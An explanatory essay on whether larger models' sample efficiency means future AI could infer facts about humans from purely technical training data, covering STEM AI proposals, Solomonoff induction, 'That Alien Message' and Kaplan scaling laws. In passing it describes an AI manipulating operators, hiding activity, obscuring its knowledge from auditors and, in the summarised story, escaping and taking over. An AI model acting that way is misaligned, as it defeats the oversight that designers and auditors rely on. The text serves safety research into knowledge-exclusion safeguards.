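# Sample efficiency and model size as evidence that future AI will be a near-ideal reasoner

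## What sample efficiency measures, and why it matters for AI kept ignorant of people

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A student who can do long division after three worked examples is more sample-efficient than one who needs thirty. Larger neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, tend to be more sample-efficient than smaller ones. They learn more from each piece of text in training and often need fewer examples in a prompt to pick up a new task.

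Engineers care about sample efficiency because data and computing time cost money. It also matters for safety. Several researchers have proposed making powerful AI safer by training it only on technical material, so that it learns a lot about physics or mathematics and very little about people. The plan fails if the system can use hints in that material to work out what its designers left out. The more a system learns from each hint, the harder it is to keep ignorant, and the extreme case is a reasoner that draws every conclusion its data allow. The plan's value depends on how close real systems come to that extreme, and whether making them larger brings them closer.

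### Training without people in the data

The idea is older than today's large language models. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but cannot model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant made a fuller case for avoiding models of humans, mainly because they worried that these models would make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city and people review the design. If the AI knows nothing about people, the fact that its design looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI has a model of human approval, the design may look good because the AI has worked out what people approve of, much as a student who crams past papers can score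 well without knowing the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. A system that goes wrong because of an error in its construction can do more damage if it has a psychological model of its operators, since it can more easily hide its activity, find loopholes they overlooked and manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant put both concerns in terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They want the mutual information between what the system knows and what people prefer to be low.

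The best-known concrete version is "STEM AI", which Hubinger (2020) described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Designers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems and use inspection tools to check that its reasoning stays within that sandbox. Hubinger noted that a model that reasons only about technical questions could still build other models that reason about more. Bengio and colleagues (2025) offer a looser variant in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Designers would choose a domain, have a general AI that does not act on its own generate synthetic data in it, and train a narrow AI on that data. They would choose the domain so that the narrow AI lacks expertise in persuasion and hacking. This version aims to remove expert skill, so it can tolerate the narrow AI having some general awareness that people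 exist. The narrow AI would presumably have some, because a general AI trained on human writing would pass part of its knowledge of people into the data it generates.

Some objections to keeping an AI ignorant of people have nothing to do with sample efficiency. Hubinger points out that such an AI cannot help align other AIs with people. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that developers would accept such a loss of usefulness, and suspected that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people already has something deeply wrong with it. Both may be right, but sample efficiency bears on the narrower question of whether the AI would stay ignorant.

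### What technical data give away

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract tasks reveal a little about their origins. Three examples show how traces of people get into data that never mention them.

Units of measurement are one source of information about people. The lumen, the standard unit of light output, weights each wavelength by the sensitivity of the human eye, which peaks in the green at about 555 nanometres. A dataset that rates lamps of many colours in both watts and lumens therefore contains a rough response curve for the human eye, even if the word "eye" appears nowhere in it.

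The problems engineers choose to solve reveal more about people. Aircraft engineers keep cabin pressure at or above the level found at an altitude of about 2,400 metres, size the seats and doors, and limit the force a pilot must apply to the controls. From these specifications alone, a careful reader could infer that the occupants breathe oxygen, roughly how tall and wide they are, and how hard they can push.

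Pure mathematics also carries information about the people who wrote it. Base ten matches the number of human fingers. Textbooks start with what their readers find easy and move to what they find hard, and mathematicians break proofs into lemmas short enough for a reader to hold in mind. Kumar and Garrabrant note that puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, makes the general point that an observer can learn something from human artifacts about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them.

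Deleting the traces one by one is hard because most facts connect to others. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how anyone would build an AI that predicts everything in the world superbly except the contents of one basement. The AI would likely build something that is technically not a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime could find out by calculating 3 × (100 + 10 + 1). Training datasets are also so large that it is difficult to be sure all unwanted material is gone, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

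Still, traces of people in data differ in what an AI could infer from them. A table of lumens is good evidence that somebody with eyes made it, but almost no evidence of how that person responds to flattery or threats, which an AI would need to know to manipulate them. "Inferring humanity" can mean anything from noticing that the data had makers to predicting how those makers will behave, and evidence that an AI can do one is weak evidence that it can do the other.

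### Loss, tokens and power laws

A language model reads text in tokens, chunks that average a little less than an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says modern training involves billions of parameters and trillions of tokens.

At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 3.0 nats if it gave it a probability of one in twenty. Lower loss is better, but there is usually a minimum that no predictor can get below, called the irreducible loss. For a fair coin this is 0.69 nats per toss, and text presumably has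 some unpredictability of the same sort.

Sample efficiency in the first sense measures how few training tokens a model needs to reach a given loss. If one model reaches a loss of 3.0 after 10 billion tokens and another after 2 billion, the second model is five times as efficient at that loss (a data-efficiency multiplier of five). The second sense concerns in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. A model that gets 80% of answers right after four examples is more efficient in this sense than one that needs sixteen.

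Both senses of sample efficiency matter for an AI kept ignorant of people. Efficiency per training token determines what the system knows when training ends, and efficiency per example determines what it can work out later from the new traces of themselves that users leave in every request.

Researchers usually summarise how loss falls with a power law. For data it looks like this:

L(D) = E + B / D^α

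Here D is the number of training tokens, E the irreducible loss, B a constant and α the exponent. In an invented example, E is 1.7, the reducible part is currently 1.0, and α is 0.1. Doubling the data cuts the reducible part by about 7%, to 0.93. Halving the reducible part takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. A formula of the same form can describe loss as a function of parameters. Because the exponents are small, loss falls steadily, but each substantial reduction takes a large increase in data or parameters.

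Loss is an average over tokens, so it can hide the inferences that matter here. Suppose that knowing about eyes would lower a model's loss by one nat on one token in a million. Its average loss would fall by a millionth of a nat, too little to see on a chart. A model could therefore get very close to the lowest possible loss without having made the inference.

### The ideal inducer

The reasoner at the far end of this scale is the ideal inducer: it draws from its data everything the data support, with no limit on computation. The standard formal version is Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives short programs more weight:

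M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The weight M(x) of a string of data x is a sum over all programs whose output begins with x, where each program p contributes one half raised to the power of its length in bits, ℓ(p). The programs run on some fixed general-purpose computer, and no valid program is the beginning of another. The inducer's probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb) divided by M(x). A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, so simple explanations dominate until the data rule them out.

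Suppose a computable process generates the data, and a program of K bits describes that process. Over the whole infinite future, the inducer's expected total extra loss, compared with someone who knew the process from the start, is at most about K × 0.69 nats, give or take a constant that depends on the choice of computer. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that extra loss is at most about 690 nats.

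No machine can run the procedure, because doing so would require determining which programs eventually print something and which run forever. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, predicts in this way and at each step takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress another way such models differ from any agent that could be built. Traditional ideal agents stand outside their environment and can model it in every detail, whereas a real agent is part of the world and can only use models small enough to fit inside itself.

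If two accounts of the people who produced the data are equally simple and fit the data equally well, an ideal inducer will always consider them equally likely. It extracts all the information the data contains, but that may not include a usable human psychology.

### The argument under test

With these terms in place, the case against relying on ignorance goes as follows.

1. Sample efficiency grows with model size.
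2. The growth will continue as models get larger.
3. The limit of that growth is near-ideal inference.
4. An ideal inducer could recover humanity from the human traces in technical data.
5. Designers should therefore assume that a sufficiently advanced system will recover it.

The first premise has direct experimental support, beginning with a 2020 finding that larger language models reach the same loss with fewer tokens. The second is an extrapolation of a kind that has often held up in this field. The step to near-ideal inference is much bolder, because sample efficiency could rise in every measurement and still level off far below the ideal. A model could also approach the limit of its design without reaching the best possible performance. Support for the fourth premise comes mostly from thought experiments, the most famous being Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message".

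People who work on idealised agents sometimes largely assume the third premise. Michael Cohen, defending the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, argued that the agent would be vastly superhuman because it approaches Bayes-optimal reasoning about its observations, though he admitted he had no proof. (A Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected error possible when the distribution of tasks is known.) He also said that early in its life the agent would use low-fidelity models of its surroundings and would need evidence before it considered slower, more detailed ones. So even in his argument the agent becomes a near-ideal reasoner only over time, and what it can infer before then is a separate question.

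### Should designers assume the worst?

The conclusion is advice about design, so it depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A designer who assumes an ideal reasoner, when real systems fall far short of one, gives up a safeguard that would have worked. Seeing no use in leaving out data about people, the designer turns to systems that model the people supervising them, which brings the weaker audits that troubled Kumar and Garrabrant. The opposite mistake is to find that leaving out the data works on today's models and then rely on it for a much stronger system, which may have inferred a model of people that nobody is looking for. If it has, its auditors would still treat a good-looking transit plan as independent evidence when it no longer was.

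Christiano gives the best reason for assuming the worst case. He worries about an AI that answers questions by predicting what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows. Withholding all information about people from the AI would block one route to that failure. But he expects some information to leak, and he compares the plan to security through obscurity because its safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting more sophisticated. He says moderate leakage might be fine, but he would much rather have methods that work even when the AI has a good model of people. The discussion under his essay raises a practical difficulty. To check that a system is ignorant of people, one would train a second system to extract such knowledge from it. The test works only if the second system doesn't already know about people, and training it to answer questions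 about them may teach it the facts. If designers limit the second system's training time or computing power to prevent that, the first system may easily obscure what it knows.

How far this reasoning applies depends on whether anything is working against the designer. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes several reasons for pessimism that people tend to conflate. Closing most loopholes achieves little against an adversary, who will use whichever one is left. The training procedure is not selecting for danger, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might produce. On that view, whether training on technical data yields a model of people is a matter of probability, which experiments can help to estimate. Training does make such a model more likely, because it favours any trace of people that lowers the loss. A finished system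 with its own aims and a reason to find out who controls it would be an adversary, and every loophole would then need to be closed.

Shlegeris also describes how cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a scheme that is secure under this assumption will also be secure against weaker eavesdroppers. This is a good reason to look for safety methods that would hold against an ideal reasoner, but it isn't evidence that future systems will be ideal reasoners.

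The strongest argument against always planning for an unlimited reasoner is that a designer who does so may end up with nothing to build, because such a reasoner would defeat many safeguards besides missing data. Yudkowsky, who is not optimistic about these matters, grants that an exclusion good enough in practice would satisfy most of the practical reasons for having one.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, goes further and treats knowledge boundaries as one of the main ways to keep AI safe, arguing that intelligence cannot make up for missing knowledge. Luuk measures intelligence by how often a system's proposed hypotheses pass a test, holding its accessible knowledge and computing budget fixed. In the paper's simulations, a searcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random.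 If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of success at each step is β + (1 − β)r. A perfect searcher, with β = 1, can therefore never be more than ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 in the simulations gained only 2 to 12%.

That ceiling is less reassuring than it seems, because it assumes that every hypothesis must be tested and that the test takes equally long whoever proposes it. Human traces are already in the training data, so a better reasoner can infer more from them without waiting for an experiment. Luuk's separation of knowledge from intelligence is still useful because it shows that the dispute is about whether the boundary includes facts that nobody wrote down but that follow from facts somebody did.

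Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that filtering potentially harmful information out of training data reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading its capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Knowledge of people is a very broad domain, which ought to make it a good target, but it is also mixed into nearly everything people write. If ignorance of people is the only thing keeping a system safe, these results are far too weak to rely on, and designers should be as cautious as Christiano. With other safeguards in place, the system could stay safe even if some knowledge of people got through, and the fact that an uncomputable reasoner would infer the rest is a poor reason to give up the exclusion.

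## Three frames of a falling apple: what a perfect reasoner could infer from little data

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known support for the premise that a perfect reasoner could infer what humanity is like from technical data. The story is more about physics than people, and a physicist has since argued that its central claim is wrong. The dispute helps distinguish what a perfect reasoner could do with a small dataset from what information the dataset contains.

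### Stars that blink once a second

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 by our standards. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, in a sequence timed so that it appears properly only through telescopes on Earth. Each star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so people can write the sequence as a string of ones and zeros. It lasts about a month and a half and stops after 4,194,304 digits. The string nearly repeats every 16,384 digits, which suggests a picture, so analysts lay it out as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 digits in each cell.

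After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and only the projection theory fits it. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to revise their laws. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

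The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim beings who run this world as a simulation. The people inside work out how the senders think, talk them into granting internet access and take over. The simulated people represent an AI, and the senders its designers.

The people in the story infer physics from a handful of grids, but they need millennia of grids to learn the senders' psychology, and they learn it only once the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach the word for "rock". They therefore learn about the senders' minds from pictures of the senders and lessons the senders give, which is far more than an AI trained on technical data would get. A reader objected that the story's heroes already have a whole world's experience before the first star blinks. Yudkowsky thinks this head start isn't essential, because mathematicians who had never seen a flat picture of a solid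 object would still have invented vector spaces and projections.

### Einstein and the webcam

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using sensory data as efficiently as Solomonoff induction would. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, and the laws of physics are short when written down. A reasoner that could search all short laws would therefore reach general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, very early. Yudkowsky suggests that a Bayesian superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have the theory as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. It might even guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

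Considering a hypothesis is far from concluding that it is true, and Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might still be ahead. In the weakest sense, an ideal inducer considers general relativity before it sees any frames, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable law some weight from the start. The claim is about the frames only if it means that general relativity holds a noticeable share of the weight after three of them.

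Yudkowsky also gives a limit on how fast anyone can learn. One bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A reasoner at that limit needs 30 bits to single out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones. A reasoner that eliminates only a quarter of the possibilities with each bit needs about 72, so the first has a data-efficiency multiplier of 2.4 relative to the second. By comparison, one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, contains about 7.4 million bits.

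However, he would bet, though not at extreme odds, against any real system approaching this ideal. He says he would like to declare that nobody, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come remotely close to using sensory information efficiently, but he doesn't trust himself to set such limits.

### What three frames fix and what they leave open

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* On titotal's reading of the claim, three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of a superintelligence's list of hypotheses, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decently high likelihood. This is fair on Newton, since Yudkowsky suggests that Newtonian mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis, but it overstates what Yudkowsky wrote about general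 relativity.

The essay starts by assuming that the reasoner has somehow worked out the image format. One frame rules out every world incompatible with it, which still leaves infinitely many. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, markings near the middle of the red patch shift more than markings near its edge. Some markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions explains these changes. The third frame shows that speed can change.

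The third frame lets the reasoner estimate the apple's acceleration. If the apple's heights are y₁, y₂ and y₃, the change in its motion is y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, which gravity makes about 11 millimetres at 30 frames a second. If each pixel covers one millimetre and the reasoner can place the apple to within half a pixel, it measures this change as 11 pixels, give or take 1.2. So it knows the acceleration to about 11%, though only in pixels per frame squared, because it doesn't know how large a pixel is or how long a frame lasts. It can't yet check that the acceleration is constant, since some constant acceleration will fit any three heights exactly. The fourth frame provides the first test, and later frames soon add less. titotal asks what frame 21 would add to the first 20.

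Under Newton's law, masses attract each other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance, which is a much larger claim than constant acceleration. Simpler accounts fit the frames just as well: the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a fixed force, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's account also needs an unseen body about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against assuming such a body.

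A second apple in the picture would make a force between masses harder to infer, because the attraction between the apples is too weak to see. Both accelerate downwards at the same rate, and neither visibly moves towards the other, which looks like evidence against such a force. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, so each accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared and moves just over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about a tenth of this, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to set up an experiment deliberately, with a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

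The webcam is also too imprecise to show how gravity varies with distance. Gravity weakens by about one part in six million over half a metre of height near the ground, but an estimate from three frames is accurate only to one part in nine. General relativity's corrections to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface are even smaller, less than one part in a billion. Astronomers used telescopes to tell the two theories apart, observing that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts and that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

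By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two theories' weights after some data equals the ratio beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the data. If both give every pixel practically the same probability, the ratio of their weights barely changes. If general relativity took 100 more bits to specify than Newton's law, its weight would be about 10³⁰ times smaller before the first frame and still about 10³⁰ times smaller after the thousandth.

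Some of titotal's readers replied that general relativity might be about as short as Newton's law for a reasoner as familiar with curved spaces as people are with flat ones. They added that the computation needed to simulate a law is irrelevant, because Solomonoff induction penalises a program's length and ignores its running time. titotal doubted that general relativity would rank above Newton's law without the facts about light and electromagnetism that led Einstein to it. Nobody has settled which description is shorter. If the readers are right, the reasoner could be considering general relativity at the third frame, but almost entirely because of the theory's simplicity rather than evidence from the apple.

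### What a picture gives away about its maker

titotal's critics have a stronger reply, which is that a real picture contains far more than the position of an apple. Even the raw numbers have a recognisable structure. In an uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, each byte resembles the one three places later and the one 1,920 places later. From this a reasoner could guess that the data form a grid with three values in each cell. Shading and perspective suggest solid objects and a source of light. The three colours come into focus at slightly different points, which hints at how the lens bends light.

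Soon after the story appeared, one reader listed what an AI might learn from a video of a falling rock. Drag on the rock would give the density of the air, and lens flare would give clues to the camera's structure. The colours would show which parts of the spectrum the camera's makers see, and the camera's existence would suggest that they use sight rather than sonar. Others objected that three colour values are far too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and that wind resistance might be lost in the noise. They are probably right about much of the physics, but the clues about the camera's makers come from human choices and don't depend on precise measurement. Manufacturers choose red, green and blue filters to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in the human eye, so every picture records colour as three values.

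titotal reveals near the end of the essay that its apple and grass are computer graphics. Neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's played any part in making them, so a reasoner that deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been deducing something about a world that did not produce them. This is a good argument against inferring deep physics from a picture. It has less force against inferring people, because an artist decided to draw an apple and chose how red to make it.

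In June 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether limited reasoners could make sense of strange data. It gave readers an unexplained binary file and two weeks to describe the process that had generated it, which they did in two days. They first recognised the file as 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format, then noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones and that others came in pairs of opposite sign. The winning program starts from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. It takes numbers x and y from a queue, adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end, and halves any number that has grown too large. The program reproduces the file exactly in fewer than 500 characters, whereas an ordinary zip program shrank the file only to about 10,000 bytes.

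The result shows that people can sometimes find a short explanation that a standard compression program misses. But the file was an easy case. In *Alien Message Contest: Solution*, the organiser regretted using a standard number format and noted that the message contained the entire run of the system that produced it. A webcam picture, by contrast, is a few noisy measurements of a much larger system. The organiser also said that a message made with a cryptographic random number generator would have been nearly impossible to decode, even though a short program can produce one.

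### From laws to pixels

To predict a picture from a law of gravity, a reasoner also needs linking rules, which connect the law to the data. These rules specify where the camera is, which way it points, how it turns light into numbers and in what order it writes them out. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) treats a complete theory as a pair of programs, one that generates the universe and one that extracts what a particular observer sees. Among pairs that reproduce the observations, he selects the one with the smallest combined length.

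Hutter's approach measures the simplicity of a law by counting the bits needed to describe both the law and its link to observations. A model of the planets with the Sun at the centre is simpler than one with the Earth at the centre, but astronomers then have to convert its positions into what they see from Earth. If both models were perfectly accurate, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits than the conversion added.

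He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Finding the observer takes far fewer bits. Picking out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75, picking out the Earth from the eight planets takes 3, and picking out one person takes 33.

One of titotal's readers argued that most of the complexity nevertheless lies in the linking rules. The reasoner must infer that a camera is taking a picture on an Earth-sized planet with apples on it. Since the length of the law and the length of the link count equally, an ideal inducer might prefer an ugly law with a short link. For example, a program that draws a red disc on a grid of pixels and moves it down by a growing number of rows needs hardly any link, because it models only the pixels. Hutter's 111 bits are a low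 estimate of the link that a real physical law would need, since they locate a person in a finished simulation of the cosmos and leave out the workings of a lens or a file format. Hutter also leaves out the random events that decided which stars and apples came to exist.

A defender of Yudkowsky's claim answered that even a thousand linking rules, each as long as Newtonian physics, could plausibly fit into a few megabytes, which is about as much data as a few images contain. On Hutter's estimates, the laws of physics would take between 16,000 and 160,000 bits, or 0.2 to 2% of a raw frame. A hypothesis containing them would rank above the program that draws a disc if it saved more bits in describing the frame than it added in length. Optics and geometry might well save enough, because they account for shadows, highlights and perspective across the whole picture. Newton's inverse-square law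 would save almost nothing beyond what constant acceleration already saves. How far a perfect reasoner would get therefore depends on how many of the frame's 7.4 million bits reflect physical law rather than sensor noise or accidents of the scene, and nobody in the debate has worked out that number.

### How much error an ideal inducer can make

The limit on an ideal inducer's total extra loss has a counterpart for squared error, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999), calls it the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. It looks like this:

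Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ K × ln 2, summed over every step and every possible next symbol

Here μ is the true probability of a symbol given everything before it, and M is the probability the inducer assigns to that symbol. E is the average over the sequences the true process might produce. K is again the length in bits of the program that describes the process, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Because the total is finite, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

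The limit doesn't restrict when the errors happen. Suppose the laws of physics and the linking rules together take 160,000 bits, so the total squared error is at most about 111,000. If the inducer gives even odds on a binary digit whose value is in fact certain, it makes a squared error of ½. It could do this for about 220,000 digits without exceeding the limit, so the theorem allows for the possibility that it learns nothing from a dataset of 200,000 bits. A raw frame is more than 30 times as long, so most of its digits would have to come after the inducer had begun to predict well.

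The inducer can predict well without finding the true law. The theorem guarantees only that its predictions converge with those of someone who knows the process but hasn't seen the scene. The inducer can also get a rare fact about people wrong and stay well within the limit. A predictor that only approximates the ideal has a weaker guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that such a predictor can fail badly in complex environments it treats as improbable.

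With little data, the result also depends heavily on the choice of computer that runs the programs. A law that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and translating between them can add hundreds of bits. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), note that the initial weights stop mattering in the long run but can have a significant effect in short-term applications. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter ranks the search for a "natural" machine as the field's most important open problem and probably its hardest. Averaging over machines does not avoid the choice, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that an average over all universal machines gives the same class of predictors as choosing a single one. After three frames, whether general relativity is "under consideration" may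 depend on the choice of machine, which the theory does not specify.

None of this should much reassure designers who want to train an AI on a technical library, because a library is not a small dataset. Trillions of tokens are many times more than the inducer needs to make all the errors its bound allows. It could also learn about people without a chapter on psychology. Yudkowsky describes a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for Earths where the stars flicker in the right order. Applied to a library, the same search would look for worlds containing authors who write these books. A real system has finite computing power, so it would need a shortcut to infer the authors from the books, and Solomonoff's theorem doesn't establish whether one exists.

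### Thirty-three bits

However well it reasons, a system cannot recover more information about people than its data carry. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

I(people; conclusions) ≤ I(people; data)

I is mutual information, which Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep low. Calculation can make information easier to use but can't add any, so the inequality holds as long as the system has no other evidence about people, such as hints in its own code.

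Yudkowsky accepts the limit, noting that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He objects when people assume that a limit must be low just because it exists. A supernova's power is also limited, he says, but he wouldn't try to shield himself from one with a flame-retardant suit. His warning is fair about the total information in a dataset, though that total can be huge even when none of it concerns a particular question.

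Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. Suppose an AI reads an unsigned proof and works out that its author belongs to a field with 8,000 members. That narrows the possibilities by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits, and habits of notation and phrasing might supply the remaining 13. Now suppose the AI wants to identify the engineer who will supervise it, and this engineer has never written anything in the library or influenced what went into it. The library then contains almost none of the 33 bits, and an ideal inducer would be nearly as ignorant as anyone else. Even if the AI could identify the engineer, that alone would not reveal what the engineer fears or whom the engineer trusts.

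General facts about humans are much easier to recover than particular ones. If an AI starts out considering 16 number bases equally likely for its makers, learning that they use base ten gives it 4 bits of information. Nearly every page of arithmetic contains those 4 bits. A million pages contain no more information about the base than one page does, but the repetition makes the fact easy for even a mediocre learner to find and almost impossible to remove from the data. A particular fact may appear once or never, so deleting it can work if nothing else in the data depends on it.

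Human psychology falls between these extremes. People share much of it, but it takes many bits to describe, and technical data may carry few of them. A reader of Yudkowsky's story argued that the clues in the video of the falling rock would narrow the possibilities somewhat, but that a wide range of psychologies could arise among oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision on a planet of the right size. Unless evolution tends to produce similar minds everywhere, an AI with only those clues would be far from knowing how to manipulate anyone. A technical library carries more information about psychology than the video, since it records which problems its authors cared about and how they reason. How much of their psychology an AI could infer from it is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot answer.

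The limit also applies only to the data a system has so far. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a 60-character request contains more bits than are needed to identify its author. Most of those bits are about the task, but some are about the person, and each new line of conversation adds more. The people in Yudkowsky's story made their progress on psychology in the same way, after their simulators started trying to talk to them.

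## The 2020 learning curves: larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) contains the best-known measurements of how much real systems learn from their data, and is the origin of the claim that larger language models need less text. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models, and measured each model's loss on pages it had not seen. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

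Loss depended far more on a model's number of parameters than on its shape. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower layers.

### Reading sample efficiency off the curves

A learning curve plots a model's loss against the number of tokens it has processed. Larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, which means they are more sample-efficient. In the most extreme comparison, a very large model needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest model that could reach the same loss.

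That factor is so large partly because the smallest model is close to the best loss it can ever reach, where progress is extremely slow. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their learning curves makes this clear:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions, and S is the number of training steps. The first term is the model's floor, the loss it would reach with unlimited training on unlimited text. The second term, which doesn't depend on N, is the loss that training has yet to remove. According to this fit, models of every size approach their floors at the same rate, and larger ones reach a given loss sooner because their floors are lower.

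For example, a model with 100 million parameters has a floor of 2.80 nats and needs about 17,800 steps to reach a loss of 3.0. A model with a billion parameters has a floor of 2.35 and needs about 3,700 steps. The most efficient number of tokens per step depends on the loss, not the model's size, so the larger model also needs about 4.8 times fewer tokens.

### How size and data combine

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted separate laws for models short of parameters and models short of data:

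L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

In the data law, D is the number of tokens in the dataset. The law comes from training one large model on subsets of WebText2, repeating each subset until the model's loss on unseen pages stopped falling.

Both exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. Halving the loss with data alone would take roughly 1,500 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the returns as a few percent per doubling.

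Those percentages assume that nothing else is holding the model back. A single formula covers cases where both size and data are limited:

L(N, D) = [ (6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D ]^0.103

The constants differ slightly from those of the separate laws because Kaplan and colleagues fitted this formula to all the runs at once. The inner exponent, 0.738, is 0.076 divided by 0.103.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters trains on 10 billion tokens. Its size term is about 19,240 and its data term is 1,800, for a total of 21,040, which gives a loss of 2.79. For a model with a billion parameters, the size term is only about 3,520. Its data term can therefore be as large as 17,520 at the same loss, so it needs 1.8 × 10¹³ / 17,520 tokens, or about 1.03 billion, which is about a tenth as many as the smaller model used.

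The result depends heavily on how much data the smaller model had:

| Tokens for the 100-million-parameter model | Its loss | Tokens the billion-parameter model needs to match it | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.51 | 92 million | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 2.96 | 534 million | 1.9 |
| 10 billion | 2.79 | 1.03 billion | 9.7 |
| 100 billion | 2.76 | 1.13 billion | 88 |

The larger model has hardly any advantage when data are scarce, but the multiplier grows without limit as data increase, because the small model runs out of capacity and extra text barely lowers its loss. Doubling the small model's data from 10 to 20 billion tokens would lower its loss by less than half a percent. The multiplier of 88 therefore reflects the small model's limited capacity more than any exceptional ability in the large one. It also relies on more text than WebText2 contains.

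Making the model another ten times larger has much less effect on the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss. According to the formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 880 million tokens to reach 2.79, only 14% fewer than the model with a billion. The percentage saved would be much larger at a loss that the billion-parameter model could barely reach. Each generation can therefore seem much more efficient than the last without getting much closer to an ideal inducer. Showing how much room is left would require comparing models with an ideal inducer.

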